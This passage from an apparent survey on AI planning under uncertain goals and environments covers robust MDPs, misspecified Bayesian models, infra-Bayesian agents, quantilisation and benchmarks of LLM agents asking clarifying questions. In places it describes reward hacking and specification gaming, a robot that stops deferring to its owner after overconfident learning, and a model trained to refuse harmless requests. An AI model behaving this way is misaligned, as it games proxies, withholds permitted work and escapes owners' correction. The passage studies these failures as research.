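Now suppose the customer may also have mixed tastes, such as valuing both drinks at 0.5. Every policy then earns 5 from that customer, so the best guarantee falls back to 5. Grand-Clément proves that observing rewards never improves the best guarantee when the set of reward functions is closed, bounded and convex. Unknown transitions had a similar effect on agents with memory.

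The machine should still respond to the customer. A policy that tries one drink at random and then serves whichever is better earns at least 5 from every customer in the set, and 9.5 from those with a strong preference. Yet the worst-case criterion ranks it equal to serving drinks at random forever. As with the shop that never reorders, the designer needs a second criterion to choose between policies with the same guarantee.

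### Several possible goals as several objectives

A designer can also treat each candidate reward function as a separate objective, so that every policy has a return for each one. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. If the objectives share the same transition probabilities, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted average of them, with positive weights. If we read these weights as probabilities, each such policy maximises expected return under some prior over the goals.

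Worst-case planning covers less of this range. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, which has two transition models, several policies achieve the highest worst-case return, 1. Their returns under the two models range from (1, 1) to (1, 2), but only the policy with returns of (1, 2) is Pareto optimal. Another Pareto-optimal policy returns (0.5, 4). Worst-case planning never selects it, but an expected-value planner would choose it if the second model had a probability above 0.2.

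Sometimes a designer can rank the possible rewards but cannot put numbers on them. Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, turns this case into a multi-objective problem by counting how often a policy earns each reward or a better one. For example, suppose early deliveries are better than punctual ones, and punctual ones are better than late ones:

| Policy | Early | Punctual or early |
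|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 90% |
| B | 20% | 80% |
| C | 10% | 95% |

A is better than B whatever the three outcomes are worth, because it has the higher percentage in both columns. Choosing between A and C requires more information about the owner's preferences. Doubt about the environment can make even the choice between A and B uncertain. If traffic could reduce A's share of early deliveries to 15%, B might be better for an owner who cares mainly about early delivery.

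### When the goal depends on the weather

Dependence between the two uncertainties also matters to a planner that maximises expected value. As before, crossing the lawn takes 7 minutes on average (5 on dry ground and 15 on wet), and the road takes 8. Suppose that the robot damages the lawn only when the ground is wet, which has a probability of 0.2. With probability 0.3, the owner cares about damage as much as 10 minutes of delay. If the two are independent, the average cost of crossing is

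7 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 10 = 7.6

and the robot should cross. If the owner always cares when the ground is wet, perhaps because new grass is growing in the rainy season, the cost is

7 + 0.2 × 10 = 9.0

and the robot should take the road. The separate probabilities are still 0.2 and 0.3. The owner cares on every wet day and on one dry day in eight.

The choice changes once the owner cares on more than half of the wet days. Replacing the uncertain goal with its average over all days therefore gives the wrong answer. The robot needs the average over wet days, because damage can happen only on those days.

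A mistake about this dependence can matter even more to a cautious planner. The average loss in the worst fifth of cases is 18 minutes if the uncertainties are independent, and 25 if the owner always cares when it is wet. This average, called the conditional value at risk, is also the highest expected loss that an adversary could produce by changing the probabilities. Grand-Clément describes an adversary who may multiply the probability of any case by up to 5, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. In the independent case, the adversary raises the probability of wet ground and a caring owner from 0.06 to 0.3, and that of wet ground and an indifferent owner from 0.14 to 0.7. The risk-averse planner of Brown, Niekum and Petrik reweights reward functions in this way but assumes the transition probabilities are known.

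The dependence also changes how much time the robot saves by asking whether the owner cares. If the uncertainties are independent, asking saves 0.3 minutes on average, while checking the ground first saves 2 minutes. After checking the ground, the robot gains nothing by asking, because the road is faster on wet days anyway and the robot does no damage on dry days. If the owner cares on every wet day, asking without checking the ground saves 2.1 minutes, because the robot can infer from a "no" that the ground is dry.

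### One posterior for both

A Bayesian machine can handle such links with a joint posterior over the goal θ and the unknown facts about the environment φ:

P(θ, φ | data) ∝ P(θ, φ) × P(environment data | φ) × P(person's choices | θ, φ)

*Bayesian Policy Optimization for Model Uncertainty* (2018) includes both the unknown goal and the unknown environment in the hidden variable of a Bayes-adaptive MDP. An optimal policy then chooses actions partly for what they reveal about both.

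Some systems use separate priors for the goal and the environment. One agent in *Active inference* (2019) crosses a grid with one distribution over the transitions and another over the location of the reward. If an agent observes moves and rewards directly, and each observation depends on only one of the two unknowns, beliefs that start independent stay independent. Evidence from people usually makes them dependent, because people's choices depend on both what they want and what the world is like.

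### Wrong model or wrong goal?

Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that the owner minds crossing the lawn as much as a 20-minute delay, whatever the weather. Independently, there is a 0.2 probability that the lawn is wet. The owner can see the lawn and always chooses the best route, but the robot cannot see the lawn. The owner takes the road, which is the best route if the lawn is wet, the owner minds crossing it, or both.

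The probability that the owner minds rises to 0.68, and the probability of a wet lawn rises to 0.45. The two are no longer independent, since the probability that both are true is 0.14 rather than 0.31, the product of the separate probabilities. Evidence about the lawn is therefore also evidence about the owner's goal. If a camera shows that the lawn is dry, the robot can be certain that the owner minds, but if the lawn is wet, the probability that the owner minds falls back to 0.3.

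Watching for longer helps only if the two explanations predict different things. If the weather changes independently from day to day, the probability that the owner minds rises from 0.68 to 0.91 after a second trip by road. If the robot instead suspects that the lawn is permanently boggy, the probability stays at 0.68 no matter how often the owner takes the road.

When a robot's plan goes wrong, it may have misjudged its environment or what its owner wants. If the owner stops it halfway across the lawn, it may have underestimated the damage its wheels do, or how much the owner minds having anyone on the grass. Lighter wheels would help only in the first case, so the robot should inspect the grass or ask the owner before it changes its plans.

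*Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents* (2017) presents an easier case, in which an agent takes a long detour and stops in the upper left corner of a map. The stopping place reveals the goal, so the program infers that the agent believed a wall blocked the shorter route. An observer who saw only the first half of the journey would also have to consider other destinations.

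People may also have wrong beliefs about the robot. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) computes a joint posterior over a person's goal and the person's idea of how the robot behaves. It finds the probability of a goal by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations that include it.

When goal and environment are both uncertain, the number of combinations to check grows quickly. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) infers a person's goal and beliefs together with the true state of the environment. To keep the calculation exact, it allows only beliefs that distribute a fixed number of equal units of probability among the possible states. With ten possible starting states and three units, there are 220 possible beliefs. Five possible goals would give 5 × 10 × 220 = 11,000 combinations of goal,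 state and belief.

### Learning goals from someone with different equipment

A machine may also learn from a person whose equipment responds differently from its own. Suppose a driver with winter tyres takes an icy shortcut. A self-driving car that assumes the driver's tyres slip as badly as its own may conclude that the driver likes driving on ice.

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, calculate how much such a difference can matter. They compare a learner that sees demonstrations from a different environment with one that sees demonstrations from its own. The resulting policies' true returns differ by at most

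γ × R × D/(1 − γ)²

where R is the largest absolute reward. D measures the mismatch, by adding up the differences between the two environments' transition probabilities for each state and action and taking the largest total. Suppose R = 1 and D = 0.01, which could mean that one probability is half a percentage point too high and another is half a point too low. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.9, out of a maximum possible return of 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 out of 100, so it guarantees almost nothing for long tasks. They also show that the bound is tight, so no better general guarantee of this form is possible.

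Sometimes the learner cannot reproduce the demonstration. If a drone demonstrates a delivery by flying over a hedge, no policy lets a robot on wheels visit the same places as often as the drone did. Viano and colleagues give a test for whether a learner can match how often the demonstrator visits each place.

Viano and colleagues' robust method trains the learner against an opponent that sometimes chooses the action in its place, which has the same effect as planning for the worst transitions in a set around the learner's own. In tests on finite and continuous problems, the method performed more stably than standard maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning when the demonstrator's and learner's environments differed. The designer still has to choose how often the opponent acts. Other methods estimate the demonstrator's environment first and then infer the reward. Viano and colleagues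 suggest adding their robust training to these methods, because the estimate will never be exact.

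## What if the truth is not among the possibilities considered?

More data can make a Bayesian robot's decisions worse. Suppose the delivery robot passes the gate every day and sees whether it is open. Its designer considered only two values for the probability that the gate is open, 0.5 and 0.9, and treated them as equally likely. The true probability is 0.7. As before, the road is worth 6.5, and the shortcut is worth 10 if the gate is open and nothing if it is closed.

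At first the robot puts the chance of an open gate at 0.7, the average of its two hypotheses. It values the shortcut at 7 and rightly takes it. Over the next 100 days, the gate is open 70 times. The odds in favour of the first hypothesis are then

0.5¹⁰⁰ / (0.9⁷⁰ × 0.1³⁰) ≈ 1,260

to 1. The robot is now more than 99.9% sure that the gate is open only half the time, so it values the shortcut at 5 and keeps to the road.

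This is a case of *misspecification*, in which the truth is not among the hypotheses the method considers. Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with one another. As data accumulate, almost all the probability goes to the hypothesis that makes the data most probable, even if it fits badly. Here the second hypothesis ends up with almost no probability because it makes 30 closed days extremely unlikely.

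The designer could catch this mistake by checking each hypothesis against the data. If the gate were open half the time, 70 open days would be four standard deviations above the expected number. If it were open 90% of the time, 70 would be almost seven standard deviations below the expected number. Neither hypothesis fits, so the designer needs to add others. The check works because the robot sees the gate every day, and it would not reveal a danger that has yet to occur.

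### Effects nobody modelled

A machine in the physical world can't solve this problem by considering more possibilities. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that an exact model of the world would need an astronomical number of states. The world also performs far more computation than any agent inside it, so no list of possibilities that the agent can handle will contain the exact truth.

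Other agents add a further difficulty, which *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) calls the *grain of truth problem*. Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that learns to do well against every strategy in the class may itself lie outside it. If Alice uses one that does, Bob's assumption about her is false.

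Standard models also leave out responses to the machine's policy. For example, human drivers may learn how a self-driving car usually behaves and take advantage of it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple example of such a response, Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box, or take both the box and a visible $1. A predictor has put $10 in the box only if it expected the agent to leave the dollar. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the box earns $10α on average and taking both earns $(11 − 10α), so taking only the box is better when α exceeds 0.55. An agent that assumes the contents don't depend on its policy will always take both.

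### No candidate reward fits

A machine can make the same kind of mistake about goals. Suppose the owner minds the robot crossing the lawn at weekends, when children play there, but not on weekdays. The robot considers only two hypotheses, that the owner always minds or never minds, and assumes that the owner gives the wrong instruction 20% of the time. Over ten weeks, the owner allows 50 weekday crossings and stops 20 weekend ones. Each allowed crossing multiplies the odds of "never minds" by 4 and each stopped one divides them by 4, so the final odds are 4³⁰, or about a billion billion to one.

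The robot now treats every weekend objection as a slip. By the off-switch calculation, it has almost nothing to gain from waiting for the owner's decision, so it will cross on Saturday without asking. It no longer defers to the owner because the true goal was missing from its list of possible goals.

Inverse reward design has the same weakness if its features cannot express the true reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats reward hacking in language models as another case of decision making with a misspecified model, because optimisation leads the language model to produce answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

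### Is there a true reward to find?

In the weekend example, a true reward exists, and a better list would include it. Some critics doubt that people have a single true reward. A person's preferences may be inconsistent or incomplete, may change over time, and may conflict with other people's.

Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) starts from paradoxes in ethics. The following example is based on an argument about population size by the philosopher Derek Parfit:

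| Population | People | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 100 |
| B | The same 1 million, plus 99 million others | 101 for the first group, 1 for the others |
| C | 100 million | 3 |

Many people think B is better than A, because everyone in A gains and the extra people have lives worth living. They think C is better than B, because total welfare is higher and everyone has an equal share. They also think A is better than C, but no ranking can satisfy all three judgements.

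Eckersley considers a machine that assigns probabilities to several rankings. If n judgements form a cycle like this one, every ranking violates at least one of them. The probabilities of violating them therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one judgement has a violation probability of 1/n or more, which is one third here. The machine also cannot be uncertain about only one judgement, because if it were certain of the other two, it would be certain that the third is violated. Learning from people does not remove the conflict, because the same people hold all three judgements.

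A defender of assistance games can accept much of this, since the theorem supports building machines that are uncertain about their goals. But a machine that maximises expected value acts on the mean reward function, which produces a single ranking and so is certain to violate at least one judgement. The uncertainty makes a difference only if the machine uses it in some other way, for example by consulting people when a decision depends on a disputed judgement. Another reply is that people who see the cycle may decide to give up one of the judgements.

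Preferences can also be *incomplete*, meaning that a person cannot rank some pairs of options. Benavoli and colleagues argue that forced choices can then make a reasonable person look unreliable. In their model, the person balances two concerns, such as speed and safety, using a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. Suppose the weight on speed averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If an option is better by 0.5 on both speed and safety, the person always picks it. If it is better by 4 on speed and worse by 3 on safety, its average advantage is still 0.5, but the person picks it only about 76% of the time.

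A machine that assumes one utility function treats the other 24% as mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if people can say that two options are incomparable and the machine keeps a separate utility for each concern. No other action is then better on every concern than deferring to a rational person. This is a good reply to the objection that assistance games need complete preferences. However, it often leaves the machine with several actions that it cannot rank, which is a problem when it must choose one, as a car must when it approaches a junction.

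Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, builds a broader critique on this difficulty, using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. On this view, there are no correct weights to discover. A machine can list the options that no other option beats on every value, but to pick one it must apply some weights anyway, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time. Spizzirri also objects that assistance games assume people have a utility function, and that this assumption is itself a value judgement that no amount of behavioural data can justify.

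Human decision makers face the same choice and also have to pick something, so the objection is not specific to machines. It does count against presenting the result as what the person "really" wanted. Spizzirri mainly criticizes *closed* specifications, which have stopped changing in response to the people they affect, but accepts that they are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision. The machine in an assistance game keeps learning while it runs, so its specification is open in one respect. But the list of possible goals usually stays fixed, and the weekend example shows how much that can matter.

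The meaning of a goal can also change. In one of Spizzirri's examples, a designer trains an assistant to obtain consent, which the designer defines as explicit approval. The assistant then becomes part of people's lives, and they approve things because they have grown attached to it. The original definition does not distinguish this approval from a free choice.

An assistance game can allow the owner's goal to change over time by making it part of the state, but the designer must still decide which preferences count. A machine rewarded for satisfying whatever its owner wants later gains by making the owner easier to please, while one that serves only the owner's present wishes will resist changes the owner would welcome. Learning more about what the owner prefers at each moment does not settle which of those preferences should have priority.

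Conflict between people raises a similar question. Suppose that three housemates rank the robot's routes as follows:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lawn | Hedge | Road |
| Ben | Hedge | Road | Lawn |
| Cleo | Road | Lawn | Hedge |

Two of the three housemates prefer the lawn to the hedge, two prefer the hedge to the road, and two prefer the road to the lawn, so majority voting gives no best route. Defenders of assistance games can appeal to John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. If the individuals and the group all satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever every individual is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs. This makes a shared reward function possible, but someone has to choose the weights, and the housemates' choices do not provide a common scale for comparing their utilities.

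### Guarantees over sets of distributions

One way to reduce the risk of misspecification is to use less specific hypotheses. In the theory of *imprecise probability*, a belief can be a *credal set*, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. Distributionally robust optimisation uses similar sets, called ambiguity sets. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *infra-Bayesianism* applies the idea to learning agents. Each hypothesis describes only part of the environment's behaviour, and the agent plans for the worst behaviour that fits the description.

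For the gate, the designer could list "the chance of an open gate is at least 0.5 every day" and "the chance is at least 0.7 every day". The second statement can be true even if the gatekeeper's habits are very complicated. If it is true, the shortcut is worth at least 7 on average, which is more than the road is worth. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that knows the probabilities governing its own movements but describes people's behaviour only by a set of distributions.

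The agent still has to learn which statements are true. Its regret after T rounds is

T × V* − (expected total reward)

where V* is the best average reward that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not how the environment would behave within it. Appel and Kosoy prove that for some classes of problems, including tasks with several steps and finitely many states, regret need grow only in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. A hundred times as many rounds then make the average shortfall ten times smaller. If the environment is kinder than the worst case, several hypotheses may be true, and the agent does about as well as the best guarantee among them, or better.

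This relaxes the need for a true hypothesis but does not remove it. If the designer's strongest true statement is "at least 0.6", the guarantee for the shortcut is only 6, so a robot that earns 6.5 on the road has met its target. If no statement on the list is true, there is no guarantee.

Appel and Kosoy did not address how long their algorithm takes to run. In 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a fast algorithm for a special case. In this case, decisions are single-step, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. A simple version of the algorithm repeats one action for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes to reduce noise. If the average falls outside the range treated as possible, the algorithm widens the range. It then picks the action with the best worst case within that range. Over T rounds, the regret of this version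 grows like T^(2/3), and that of a refined version grows like √T. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard.

Worst-case reasoning can make an agent avoid free information, as it did for the agent that considered only the worst half of its cases. Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by still counting what the agent would have earned in the cases that an observation rules out. In that example, policy B earned 4, 10, 9 and 20 under four reward functions, and policy A earned 5, 5, 10 and 10. The agent had chosen B and then learned that one of the first two functions was true. If it still counts B's 9 and 20, its worst half averages 5 if it switches to A and 6.5 if it stays with B, so it keeps to its plan and has no reason to avoid the information.

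Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for small problems in which the state doesn't change. In their main test, one of two levers pays 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better-paying lever also occasionally loses 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worse case without assigning a probability to being in a risky world. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always choose the lever with the highest expected value.

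| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret equals the loss from pulling the worse lever 99 times. It learns which lever gives more reward and then avoids that lever. Both kinds of agent also had the risky world among their hypotheses, so the test is more about a bad prior than a missing hypothesis. If the designer had not thought of the trap, the infra-Bayesian agent would have had no reason to avoid it either.

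### Quantilisation

A designer who cannot list what might be wrong with a reward function can limit how hard the machine optimises it. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed *quantilisation* as a way to do this. The machine starts with a distribution of actions that people trust, such as what a person would probably do. It ranks those actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q.

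No action then becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the consequence: picking from the top 10% has at most ten times the expected cost of following the trusted distribution. If k is the average loss that the proxy fails to count under the trusted distribution, and the proxy never undervalues an action, then

average true value ≥ average proxy reward − k/q

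In the earlier example of reward over-optimisation, the reward model scores ordinary answers correctly, but one answer in a thousand contains a trick that scores 10 and is worth −5. The model therefore overstates the true value by an average of 0.015 per answer.

| Fraction q | Chance of a trick | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
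| 0.01 | 10% | 3.4 | **1.9** |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10 | −5 |

A designer who reduced q and watched only the score would see steady improvement until disaster. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes this criticism and also raises the question of where the trusted distribution comes from. It also objects that a quantilising machine has no particular reason to make its successors quantilise.

The guarantee also depends on how the proxy can err. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that quantilisation gives the best guarantee when the proxy can undervalue an action only by a limited amount but can overvalue one by any amount. If hidden effects could be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee, because choosing among the actions the proxy ranks highest might discard rare actions whose hidden benefits made up for the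 harm of others. *when to use quantilization* considers it right to assume unbounded effects in both directions for a fully general, autonomous task.

Carey compared quantilisers with imitation and with ordinary reinforcement-learning optimisers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping task, the proxy rewarded leaning forward, and the optimiser learned to fall over. Quantilisers had better true performance than the optimisers on all three tasks. But they clearly beat imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse on the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied to only one of those two, a pinball game.

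Long tasks are another weak point. If a machine picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Picking once from the top 10% of whole plans keeps the factor at 10, but the machine then needs a trusted distribution over plans. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a guarantee for a simpler long-running case, where an agent can stay in any state. The agent explores, then settles in a random state among those with high observed reward. Its average regret is close to zero if only a small fraction of the states give false rewards.

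Recent work applies similar ideas to programs that generate several candidates and choose one by its score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that the expected true reward has at most one peak as the program searches harder. A developer can therefore stop the search at that peak, but needs some samples of the true reward to find it. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a softer way to choose among 75 candidate robot actions, which spreads the probability over several high-scoring ones. The rate of safe task completion was 43.8% without selection, and the better settings raised it by 8 to 9 percentage points. Very soft selection lost most of that gain, and no setting was best for both safety measures under every kind of scoring error.

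### Pessimism and asking for help

In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed a Bayesian agent that plans for the worst of its plausible models and can hand over to a human mentor. Suppose the agent has three models of a new route, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, under which the route is worth 9, 8 and 2. The mentor's usual route is worth 6.5. If the agent adds models in order of probability until they cover at least 95%, it includes all three. The worst value is 2, which is below 6.5, so the agent lets the mentor decide. Once evidence reduces the third model's probability to 0.04, the first two cover 96%, the worst value is 8, and the agent takes the new route.

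Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while the chance that it hands a decision over to the mentor falls to zero. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never cause certain kinds of event that have not happened before. However, the proof assumes that the true environment is among those the agent considers. The robot with the weekend problem gives odds of a billion billion to one in favor of a false hypothesis. Any ordinary probability threshold would exclude every other hypothesis, so the robot would find no disagreement between hypotheses and wouldn't ask for help.

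Developers of language models more often use pessimism to lower scores than to call for help. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers unlike the model's typical ones. The penalty doesn't require a list of possible tricks, but it works only if bad answers look unusual and good ones do not. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) penalises uncertain rewards during training. The language model kept improving for more than 950 training steps, longer than with the other methods tested. In one comparison, a model trained with an ordinary reward model learned to refuse harmless requests, while the one trained with the penalty still answered them.

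### Proofs about a model of the world

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Russell, proposed a family of designs called *guaranteed safe AI*. Such a design has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes how the machine's actions affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which checks a proof that the machine meets the specification according to the world model

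The drone with the tube controller is a small example. In its world model, a lies between 1.0 and 1.2. The specification is the 2-metre limit, and the proof is the calculation of how much room the plan must leave for error. Anyone can check this proof without trusting the program that produced the plan, which helps when a complicated AI system does the planning. But if a is actually 1.4, the drone can break the limit even though the proof is valid for the model.

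Supporters have two good answers. The world model can use sets of possibilities, as infra-Bayesian hypotheses do, which makes it less specific and so more likely to be true. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens. For example, if the plan first holds the drone at 1 metre, the model predicts a position of at most 1.1 metres after the next step, but with a = 1.4 the drone will be at 1.3 metres. A monitor could detect the difference and switch to a backup controller while the drone is still well inside the limit.

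A monitor does not help in this way if the specification is incomplete. If the drone stays within 2 metres of its path but frightens a horse, every measurement still matches the model. A machine that is uncertain about its owner's goals might ask about the horse, but only if the concerns it considers include horses or something like them.

### Uncertainty from limited computation

A machine can have all the relevant facts and still be unsure what follows from them, just as a chess player can be unsure of the best move. Standard probability theory can't represent this kind of doubt, because any conclusion that follows from known facts has probability 1, even if nobody has worked it out.

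For many practical decisions, a robot can decide whether to calculate further in the same way that it decides whether to ask its owner a question. Suppose that a known route takes 8 minutes. The robot estimates from a few quick simulations that another route takes 8.5 minutes, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 2 minutes. Without further calculation, it would take the known route. An exact calculation might show that the other route is faster, and the expected saving, averaged over the possible results, is about 0.57 minutes. The robot should do the calculation only if it takes less time than that. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this way of valuing computation around 1990. Deciding exactly which calculations to do can take too long, so programs only estimate the value of a calculation roughly.

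In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed a more general theory, *logical induction*. A program assigns probabilities to mathematical statements like market prices, and simple trading programs bet on statements that nobody has proved yet. The program sets the prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Its probabilities then become reasonable long before proofs are available. However, the algorithm is far too slow to use.

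Limited computation also affects what a machine can learn about goals. A person who cannot work out an option's consequences may choose against their own interests, and a machine that has to approximate its posterior may misjudge its own uncertainty. Even so, simulations by Benavoli and colleagues suggested that a rough estimate of that uncertainty is better than none.

Engineers have a similar problem with neural networks. They can calculate a network's response to any one input but cannot check every input, so they test a sample. If 1,000 randomly chosen tests produce no failure, the engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3% for inputs drawn in the same way. The tests give no such assurance about kinds of input the engineers did not sample.

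## How do current AI agents handle unclear goals and unfamiliar conditions?

Most current AI agents run on a language model. A program called a *harness* gives the model a task in ordinary words and a set of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes some reasoning and chooses an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model stops.

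The delivery robot in the earlier examples represents its uncertainty with explicit probabilities, such as a 0.3 probability that its owner minds it crossing the lawn. A language-model agent usually has no explicit list of possible goals and no posterior over models of its environment, so researchers have to infer its uncertainty from its questions, its stated confidence and the differences between repeated runs. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent write uncertainty scores next to each action. But the scores are text generated by the same model, and nothing ensures that its actions depend on them.

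### Do agents ask?

An agent with an unclear task can ask, guess or stop. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps (missing, ambiguous or contradictory details). One request asked about "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated person, who supplied a detail only when asked about one of the gaps. The agent had to fill every gap to solve a task. The table counts a task as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

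| Tasks | Model | Solved with all details given | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Useful questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Programming | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
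| Programming | GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Programming | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

Part of the drop comes from requiring agents to fill every gap. An agent with an independent 0.6 probability of asking about each of four gaps will ask about all four in only 13% of attempts. Given three attempts, it will do so at least once 34% of the time, which is close to the success rate of the two better models on database tasks. Newer models have since replaced all four models tested, so the test results may no longer describe the best agents.

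Asking all the questions at the start would not have solved the problem. When Claude Opus 4.6 could not explore the database, it asked about only 11% of the gaps, because most became clear only during the work.

Agents' behavior also depends on what kind of information is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, removing a different kind of information each time, such as context (for example, which file to use) or constraints (rules about what the agent may do).

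| Missing information | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The last row is partly a result of the design, since an agent can hardly obey a rule it was never given. But the row also shows why missing constraints are dangerous. The task still looks complete without them, as it did with the reward function that omitted lava, whereas a missing goal tends to stop the work.

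Agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of underspecified runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6% with the fourth, so the software around the model also affects how often agents ask. Nobody answered these questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of an answer by replacing each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the full task. The estimated success rate rose by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when the constraints were missing, because agents seldom asked about them.

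### What is a question worth?

The earlier calculation of the value of asking compares how much a question is expected to improve a decision with the time it takes. A language-model agent has no explicit probabilities for that calculation, so developers have tried to use prompts or training to make agents ask when the improvement is worth the time.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from existing tasks and gave agents a simulated user to question. Being able to ask questions raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate on 100 tool-use tasks from 47% to 78%. GPT-5.2 gained about as much, but it asked questions in 97% of its runs, compared with 73% for Opus. They then varied how the user was described in Claude Sonnet 4.5's prompt. The last column gives the gain in the average share of checkpoints passed, compared with runs where the agent could not ask questions.

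| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy | 124 | 16.7 points |
| None | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working, but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The extra questions brought diminishing returns. Removing the description of the user as "very busy" added 62 questions and 6.6 points, or about a third of a finished task per question over 300 runs. Describing the user as waiting added another 80 questions, which yielded about a twelfth of a task each. If a finished task is worth an hour of the user's time, the first group is worthwhile when a question takes the user less than about 19 minutes, and the second when it takes less than about 5. Pu and colleagues did not make this comparison and leave a full calculation of the questions' value against their burden to future work.

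The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, supplied missing information at different points in a task. If C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depended on the missing information, they reason that

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

because the agent cannot undo those actions. On the tool-use tasks, agents without the missing goal succeeded 40% of the time, counting the best of three attempts. Learning the goal a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, but learning it at 30% raised it only to 50%, and at 70% it no longer helped. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly. The samples were small, with between 5 and 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of information.

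In a separate test, Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming 50% of the way through on average. That is far too late to ask about the goal. A sensible agent would settle the goal early and ask about data after seeing what was available.

Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 for a question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end it also earned the fraction of gaps it had found. With four gaps, finding one more is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and a question pays if its chance of finding a gap is above

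0.1 / (0.55 + 0.1) ≈ 0.15

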